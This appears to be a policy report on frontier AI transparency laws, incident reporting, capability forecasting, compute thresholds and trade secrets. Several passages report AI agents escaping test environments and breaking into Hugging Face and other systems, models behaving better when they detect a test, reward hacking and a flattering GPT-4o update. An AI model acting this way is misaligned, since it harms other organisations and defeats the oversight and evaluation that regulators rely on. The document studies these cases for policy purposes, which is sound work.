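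Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which shares most of California's definitions and duties but also requires large developers to have independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. The audit requirement is the most important difference among the three laws, because an auditor can compare a company's published claims with its internal records. Illinois also lets employees take their concerns to a hotline run by the state attorney general.

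A company that sells one model nationwide will probably write one set of documents for all three states. The confidential reports are more of a problem because each state receives its own. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sharing the reports through a secure system that financial regulators already use.

The European Union's AI Act covers many more models. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers that release their models under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations,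 a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which regulates such models. The EU has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains one way to comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that sign the safety and security chapter agree to send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, and to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Seven of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed the whole Code by December 2025. xAI had signed part of it, and Meta had signed none of it.

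Apart from the summary of training data, most of this documentation goes to regulators or business customers rather than the public, and the Code only encourages companies to consider publishing more. Signatories scored about 11 points higher on the Index than the other companies, but Wan and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the Code, which came out halfway through their work. They expect the training-data summary to have more effect, because companies disclose least about training data. Californians can read a company's safety framework but learn little about its data, while Europeans get a data summary but have no general right to read the framework.

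### The first incidents

The incident rules were first seriously tested in 2026, with poor results. AI agents run by OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the break-in to be below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's definitions help explain why. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require physical injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer. A model can break into another company's computers without doing any of these. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original one.

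European law may have a similar gap. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident and had not said whether it reported the health portal breach to the AI Office. LawAI attributes this partly to uncertainty about what counts as a serious incident, and would interpret the reporting duty more broadly.

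These definitions are hard to write. If the threshold is too low, officials get too many trivial reports, and if it is too high, they learn about a dangerous pattern only after someone gets hurt. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares the problem to a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the government still had not settled what counts as a reportable incident under that law. But the Hugging Face case was clear-cut. An AI system left its test environment and attacked another company, yet a state that had set up a reporting system to get early warning of dangerous models had no right to a report.

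*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California is putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to help by making companies produce evidence that officials can check. On this view, a law that misses the Hugging Face break-in fails in its main purpose. The study calls on California to make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents and to build a stronger system of outside evaluation. It considers practical choices the most important now, such as which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials should sort the reports they receive.

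California passed two laws on auditing in 2026. SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Recommendations announced in November go much further (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). They call for safety standards set by the state, compulsory independent testing, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown, all of which would need new legislation.

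### Could Congress override the states?

The Trump administration wants federal law to displace state AI laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs Congress or a court.

The leading proposal in Congress is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the draft would create federal duties much like those in state laws, covering transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification. In return, it would for three years block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to American Action Forum's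 *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, states would keep their consumer protection laws and other laws that apply to everyone. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that nobody had formally introduced the draft, and that it could conflict with some of California's new proposals on testing.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 therefore remain in place for now. OpenAI has endorsed their shared approach as the basis for a national standard, an idea it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. If Congress adopted that approach without compulsory audits, the federal law could remove the strongest part of the Illinois law while appearing to keep the rest.

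### A disclosure law that employers could ignore

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, shows how little a disclosure rule can achieve. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such tools.

The main figure in the audit is an impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. Local Law 144 doesn't forbid employers to use a tool with a low ratio. Its premise is that publishing the number will put pressure on them.

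In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these disclosures on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit results from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer has to comply only if its tool largely replaces or outweighs human judgment, and the employer decides whether it does. When a website has no audit, an outsider can't tell whether the employer doesn't use such a tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

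Nearly all the audits that employers did publish had impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair, but employers with bad results also had good reason to decide that the law did not cover them, so the published audits are a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department in charge of enforcement had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, staff misdirected most of the calls. Relying on complaints was a mistake from the start, because applicants can't easily complain about a tool they haven't been told about.

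SB 53 avoids part of this problem. It covers a small number of well-known companies, and anyone can see whether one of them has published a framework, so a missing document is evidence of a violation, which it was not in New York. The confidential reporting duties are more like Local Law 144 because the developer first judges whether an event counts as a critical safety incident. If it decides not to report the event, officials may never learn of it.

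### A first step or a substitute for safety rules

Supporters of the state laws mostly agree that the laws are modest, and think they should be. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. A law that named particular tests in 2024 might now require companies to run tests that every model passes. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that SB 53 mostly turns existing practice into law. This has some value, because a company that keeps its safety promises no longer has to compete with one that makes none.

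The main objection is that a company can obey these laws without being safe. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) points out that SB 53 does not prohibit the release of any model, however dangerous. A developer must follow its own framework, but it decides how demanding the framework is. This could encourage developers to promise less, since a vague commitment is harder to break than a precise one. If a company weakens its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish its reasons, which helps critics but does not prevent the change.

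California also has no regular way to check that companies do what they have promised. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom's view that the bill "does a little, not enough". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the law's weakness to industry lobbying. On this account, companies could now point to the law as a reason not to pass anything stronger.

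Events so far partly support each side. Disclosure has not prevented stricter rules in California, which passed its two auditing laws within a year of SB 53. Illinois added compulsory audits, and Newsom's administration is now proposing the kind of shutdown power he vetoed in 2024. But California's announcement in November cited dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments, and SB 53 did not require anyone to report the best-known one. The case for starting with disclosure depends on officials learning about dangers early enough to act, and in 2026 they learned of the most important one by means other than the law.

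## How disclosure keeps up with unpredictable systems

A system card describes one model on one date, and a safety framework reflects what the developer expected when writing it. Either can go out of date even if it was written honestly, because developers can't fully predict what their next model will be able to do, how a model will behave once people use it, or how updates, new tools and new uses will change it.

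### What developers cannot predict

**Abilities of the next model.** *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Deep Ganguli and colleagues, 2022) showed that average performance improves smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while particular skills can appear abruptly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. A developer could have forecast how well the largest version would predict text without knowing that it would learn to add.

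People can type anything into a chatbot, so a developer can test only a tiny fraction of what they will ask. Some faults are so rare that they appear only when many people use the system. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

An AI system can change after its release. A developer can retrain a model under the same name, connect it to new tools, or rewrite its system prompt, as xAI did with Grok. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and made it so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later acknowledged that its pre-launch checks had not specifically tested for flattery. Performance can also change while the model stays the same. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that the same reasoning model does better on many tasks when it gets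 more computing time to work on its answer.

### Are the sudden jumps real?

Jason Wei and colleagues called these abrupt gains "emergent" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Their dozens of examples included arithmetic and answering exam questions.

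Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the marker gives credit only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right half the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right about 3 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per digit the figure is 33 per cent, and at 95 per cent it is 77 per cent. Accuracy per digit improved steadily, but a chart of fully correct answers looks like a sudden leap. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced artificial "emergence" in image models by choosing a harsh enough measure.

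This explains many of the charts well, but it doesn't make the jumps harmless. Someone who needs a correct sum has no use for four correct digits, and an attacker needs a program that breaks into a computer. A smooth measure is also easier to find after a jump than before it. Disclosures should therefore include partial scores as well as pass rates. A model that completes seven of the ten steps in a cyberattack has a pass rate of zero, the same as a model that completes none, and only the partial score would show that its successor might complete the attack.

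### How good the forecasts are now

Forecasts of average ability have held up fairly well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results for 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale, to track progress after individual tests became too easy. The best models gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A forecast that extended the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were just arriving.

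Changes of pace are harder to predict. Looking back, Ho and colleagues found that the pace of progress had nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling within two or three months of its start. But it raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations in which the pace had not changed, so an alarm justifies little more than further investigation.

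Developers have an earlier signal, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in November 2026, and Anthropic's chief science officer followed two weeks later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength, but loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

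Models with similar losses can differ considerably in ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities, according to the Chinese technology publication 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The relationship between loss and ability also seems to be changing. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, an independent group that tests AI models, that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in the preceding years. Improvement in the models' measured abilities did not speed up by as much.

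So a developer knows more than outsiders about how strong its next model will be, but it can't reliably predict from this what the model will do. Tests after training should answer that question, but they are becoming somewhat less informative. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

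### Models that recognise a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that recognising a test changed how OpenAI models behaved. The researchers altered what the models wrote in their reasoning about whether they were in a test. The models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, when they thought they were being tested, and more when they did not.

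Anthropic's 2026 results show how this complicates a system card. Its automated audits scored four models that went through later training together for misaligned behaviour (lower is better). 机器之心 reports that the scores improved with model size and strength, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness that it was in a test, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Readers need to see the awareness score next to the behaviour score, because Fable may behave better, be better at recognising tests, or both.

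### The evidence dilemma

Lawmakers have to decide what to require while all of this is unsettled. *Trust but Verify* calls this the evidence dilemma, in which acting early and waiting can both do harm.

California's compute threshold is an example of a rule made too early. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research had found models above that threshold to be especially dangerous. Supporters meant the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation after GPT-4, assuming that better models would need much more training. That same month, OpenAI introduced o1, which improved mainly through reinforcement learning and longer thinking. The smaller o1-mini was almost certainly below the threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Despite this, SB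 53 kept the 10^26 threshold.

Waiting won't by itself bring out the evidence, because companies hold most of it. Without a duty to disclose, the public may get it only after an accident or when a company finds it convenient. Requiring disclosure is therefore a sensible first step, since it produces evidence and is easier to undo than a ban.

But a disclosure duty also has to specify what to measure, and that choice can be wrong too. Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's objection that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also objected that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, because customers don't pay for a low loss. His third objection was that limiting pretraining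 would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want.

Kaplan has an interest in the outcome, since any common limit would bind Anthropic, but the first two objections would apply equally to a law that made companies report whenever their loss fell below some value. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended that lawmakers plan to replace a measure altogether when necessary, not just adjust the number. SB 53 partly provides for this by requiring a state department to recommend changes to the law's main definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

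### Keeping documents and reports current

The simplest mechanism is to put a version and a date on every document. A useful system card identifies the exact model, the tools and system prompt that testers used, and how long the model had to think, since changing any of these can change the results. Readers can then compare one release with the next. But a document tied to a release doesn't cover what happens before it. Anthropic had three unreleased models in August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. The public could read a system card for Fable 5.2 while a considerably stronger model was already in use inside the company. The confidential summaries of internal use that SB 53 requires fill some of this gap, but only state officials see them.

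A duty to update disclosures when something changes, such as a new tool, a new test result or a retrained model, fills part of the gap after release. It is hard to decide which changes are big enough to report. SB 53 requires a new report for a substantially changed model, but a company could interpret "substantially" narrowly, and several small updates can add up to a large one. For example, Fable 5 scored 169.9 on Anthropic's index, Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. If a company considered a gain of five points too small to report, it could go from the first to the third, a gain of 9.5 points, without reporting anything. The easy fix is for companies to measure each change from the last version they documented, not from the last update.

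Incident reports reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. *The California Report* recommended a reporting system because even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every harm, and because officials could use the reports to find gaps in existing law. But the reports come only after something has happened, and they miss any event that nobody notices or that falls outside the legal definition of an incident, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

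A capability trigger imposes a duty when tests show that a model can do something specific, such as help a novice make a known biological weapon. Safety frameworks already work this way. Capability triggers are the most direct of these mechanisms because they respond to the danger itself, however the developer trained the model. Scores for finished models are also harder to manipulate than loss. To make a model look less capable, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor has a fair chance of catching the lie.

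But capability triggers depend on good tests, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They also note that such properties would probably arise during training, before anyone has run the full set of tests. Kaplan would therefore keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research the models do themselves.

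### How a compute threshold ages

Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. But what a model trained with a given amount of compute can do changes every year.

Ho and colleagues describe a model's ability *C* with the equation *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is the number of operations in training, *k* is how much ability rises with each unit of log *F*, and *b* reflects the quality of the methods and data. When methods improve, *b* rises and a developer can reach the same ability with a smaller *F*. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models. *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, so the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

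At that rate, performance that needed 10^26 operations needs about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. The estimate is very uncertain, and depending on the model family, the yearly factor could be from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave an earlier figure of three. Ho and colleagues got about nine when they looked only at models with the most efficient methods. The table shows how each rate would change the number of operations needed for a model that needs 10^26 today.

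| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 9 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 months |
| 50 times | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Kaplan's post suggests this is no longer just a forecast. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in a single training run. This shows that training compute has become a poor guide to ability, but it doesn't confirm the factor of six, which concerns what it takes to match an old model.

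Whether most Claude models fall outside California's SB 53 depends on how the law counts computation. It adds up the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by counting only the first stage. Anthropic's figure seems to use a similar count. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, an Anthropic co-founder clarified that the figure includes later training. When a developer builds a new model on an older one, California's definition would also include the computation that went into the older model, but it is less clear whether Anthropic's figure does.

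"Most" also leaves out some models, which may be the important ones. A commenter on the same post observed that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the line. If one is, Anthropic remains a covered developer and must publish and follow a safety framework. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for models above the line, and its definitions of critical safety incidents mostly refer to those models too. The law would not require a report for a capable model just below the line. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but another company might not.

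The European Union would still cover many of these models, because its threshold is 10^25. It also counts more computation. The AI Act's preamble includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, which California's definition doesn't mention, so the same model could have different totals in the two places. Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions that lawmakers would have to answer, such as whether to count a failed run that the developer restarts, or the computation of a model that keeps learning after release. The answers matter more for a company near a threshold, which has a reason to choose the lower total.

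Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. That would help now, but on the central estimate in the table it would delay the problem by only about 15 months. Outsiders would also have trouble checking which developers exceeded it. The LessWrong commenter estimated that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, then lowered the estimate after Anthropic's disclosure. A regulator relying on such estimates would have believed the law covered models that may well have been below its threshold.

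### Duties on companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would place the main duties on companies, such as those that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. They compare this to the regulation of banks and insurers, whose risky products also change quickly. By their count, the rule would cover five to ten American companies. A company above the spending threshold would stay covered if it switched to a more efficient training method. Its duties could also extend to risks not tied to a single model, such as the theft of research secrets or sabotage by an employee.

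Company-level disclosure can also show changes that no system card would. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three regular measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A rise in the first would suggest that new models may arrive faster than existing documents allow for. But Anthropic chose these measures itself, and much of the evidence behind them is sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the same subject with inside access. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

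Spending thresholds miss small companies, and the problem grows as training becomes more efficient. If a training run costs $100 million today, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would cut the cost of matching it to about $17 million in one year and under $3 million in two, even if computing power got no cheaper. Large companies would stay above the threshold because they keep spending on the next model, but a small company could match today's best models while spending far less. A law that relies on company size therefore also needs a capability trigger for smaller companies. SB 53 combines company revenue with training compute, which keeps it from covering small companies but leaves it with the weaknesses of both measures.

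### When a company changes its promises

Safety frameworks change too, and an unnoticed change can mislead readers as badly as an outdated test result. After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, someone who read a new system card alongside the old framework would have thought Anthropic still promised to stop development after a dangerous result.

A company may have good reasons to change such a promise. It may have set the limit before anyone understood the risk, and pausing alone may just let a less careful developer take the lead. But a company is also most likely to reconsider a limit when it is about to reach it, so readers should be able to see the old text, the new text, the date, the reason, and whether any existing model would have failed the old rule. SB 53 requires companies to publish the new version and their reasons, but not the comparison with existing models,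 which would be the best evidence of whether the company changed the limit to get past it.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would voluntarily delay the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The delay may do as much for safety as a pause under the old framework would have. But under that framework, Anthropic told outsiders beforehand what would cause a pause, so they could have noticed if it failed to make one. A company that decides case by case can skip the next delay without breaking any promise.

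## How the law protects trade secrets against disclosure

Developers often have a legal right to withhold trade secrets, so even an up-to-date disclosure can have gaps. Much of the unpublished information about an AI system might qualify as a trade secret, and the developer usually decides first what does. The main legal question is who, if anyone, reviews that decision. European law assigns the review to a regulator or court in some cases, while American law more often leaves the decision to the company.

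### What counts as a trade secret

American and European law use nearly the same test. Information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions:

1. It is secret, so people in the field don't generally know it and can't easily find it out.
2. It is commercially valuable because it is secret.
3. Its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The American test for a trade secret is in the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act and in state laws, and the European one is in a 2016 directive. Unlike patents, trade secrets are not registered. Hattingh (2025) points out in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that often nobody knows whether a claim is valid until someone argues it in court. The table applies the test to five kinds of information.

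| Information | Could it be a trade secret? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, unless the developer has released them | A rival with the weights could run the model without paying to train it |
| Training data | An exact list probably could, but broad categories probably couldn't | A rival could copy a list, but learns little from "public internet data" |
| System prompt | Sometimes | It may contain useful engineering, but users can sometimes extract it |
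| Test results | Unpublished ones sometimes could | They may reveal a new method or an unannounced ability |
| Known faults | Sometimes, but the claim is often weak | Rivals could avoid the same mistake, but the company may mainly want to keep customers from finding out |

A list of training data can be a trade secret even if every source on it is public. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites an American ruling that a new combination of public information can qualify. The motion gives the example of a model trained on legal documents. Any developer would think of the courts' own websites, but fewer might use Justia, a legal information site, and those that did could gain an advantage.

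Specific information is easier to protect than general information. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, imagines a company that has found a better rule for filtering its data. The rule could be a trade secret, but the company could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule.

System prompts are harder to classify. xAI can't claim secrecy for the prompts it publishes. A company that hides its prompt has to show that it took reasonable steps to protect it, and telling the model not to repeat the prompt may not be enough if users can easily get around that instruction. American and European law also let competitors work out a secret through methods such as taking apart a product they bought. It is less clear whether tricking a chatbot into reciting its prompt is lawful.

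Faults are the most important category for anyone trying to hold a developer to account. Suppose the company that sold the bank its credit model knows that the model underrates people who have recently moved house. Hattingh includes knowledge of what doesn't work among possible trade secrets, because it can save a rival from repeating a failed experiment. But if hiding the fault is valuable to the company only because the bank would otherwise stop paying for the model, secrecy protects a sale rather than an invention. Neither definition explicitly distinguishes these cases, so a company can at least try to claim trade secrecy in both. The law makes some exceptions for people who expose wrongdoing. For example, American federal law protects someone who reveals a trade secret to the government in confidence solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

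### A prison sentence and a secret score

*State v. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known American case about a person assessed with a secret algorithm. Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The risk-scoring program COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

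Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of the scores because the company kept its calculations secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that he could check the inputs, which came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire, even though he couldn't see how the program weighed them.

The court did limit how judges use COMPAS. They may consider a score, but they can't use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a score must also warn the judge that the company has kept its method secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies have raised concerns about racial bias, and that nobody had validated the program on people in Wisconsin.

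These warnings are accurate but hard to use. A judge who reads that a score may be biased doesn't know how much to discount it, and the defendant still can't show that it was wrong in his case. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The court could have required a compromise, such as having an expert examine the program in confidence, but it did not.

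### What Europeans can learn about a refusal

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court had found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't given CK enough information, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce that ruling.

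The Court of Justice held that the company must explain, clearly and concisely, how it actually used the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because most people couldn't understand them. It may be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data. Someone refused a loan could learn, for instance, that the same application with one fewer missed payment would have succeeded.

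This interpretation avoids much of the conflict with trade secrets, because the explanation that helps the applicant usually isn't the one a competitor wants. A competitor who collected thousands of these explanations might still be able to reconstruct part of the model. If a company says that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice ruled that a country can't decide the outcome in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally denying access that would endanger a trade secret.

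The right is still narrow. It covers only significant decisions made solely by automated means, so a company may argue that it doesn't apply when an employee made the final decision. The applicant also has to complain before anyone reviews the claimed secret. But the judgment shows that a company can explain a decision without publishing its model, and that someone outside the company can decide whether its secrecy claim is justified.

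Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2025, requires the Commission, national authorities and others who help apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only data strictly necessary to assess a system's risks and use their legal powers. They must keep that data secure and delete it once they no longer need it.

Article 78 gives companies less reason to refuse an inspection, because giving information to an official doesn't make it public. But it stops officials from sharing much of what they find. It preserves the exceptions in the trade secrets directive, which protect journalism and people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. A company could cite the words "strictly necessary" to resist a broad request, even though officials may not know which records matter until they have seen them.

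### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

California's AB 2013 creates a sharper conflict, because it requires developers to tell everyone about their training data. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI have had to post a "high-level summary" of it on their websites. The summary has to cover 12 topics:

- **Origin:** the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
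- **Contents:** the number of data points, the types of data, and whether the datasets include protected intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information
- **Use:** how the data serve the system's purpose, whether and why the developer cleaned or changed them, and whether it used synthetic data
- **Dates:** when the developer collected the data and first used them

California's law lets developers report the number of training data points as a range or an estimate. It covers small developers and free products as well as large companies, and applies to systems released since January 2022 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It exempts certain systems for security, aircraft and national defence, but has no exemption for trade secrets. It has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through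 its general law against unfair competition.

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a short summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court decided that trade secrets can count as such property. Monsanto had submitted data about its pesticides to the government, some of it under a promise of confidentiality. The court held that publishing the data covered by the promise would be a taking, because Monsanto had reasonably relied on that promise, but that publishing data submitted after the law changed would not be.

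xAI argued first that publishing a trade secret destroys it, so AB 2013 amounts to an outright seizure. Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won this argument about a trade secret. xAI's second argument was that the law at least imposes an unfair burden. Courts test such claims by weighing the financial damage, the purpose of the law, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected the information to stay secret. xAI began building its models in early 2023, and legislators introduced AB 2013 in January 2024. According to xAI, competitors would use the summary to find sources they were missing, while consumers would rather know how well a model performs.

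Hattingh replies that California has long required disclosures about everyday products, including cleaning chemicals and cookware, so an AI company should have expected some regulation. Hattingh also argues that people other than consumers can use the summaries. Researchers might use them to look for gaps in a model's knowledge or for sources that an attacker could have tampered with. xAI's case is stronger for older models, because a company can avoid a new rule by not offering new products in California, but it can't undo the release of a model there in 2023.

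xAI argued that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. It wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. California would have had to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely tailored to it. xAI relied partly on a 2024 ruling that applied this test to a California law requiring social media companies to report how they moderate content. It also argued that AB 2013 is too vague, because a company can't tell whether a high-level summary means "100 words or 100 pages".

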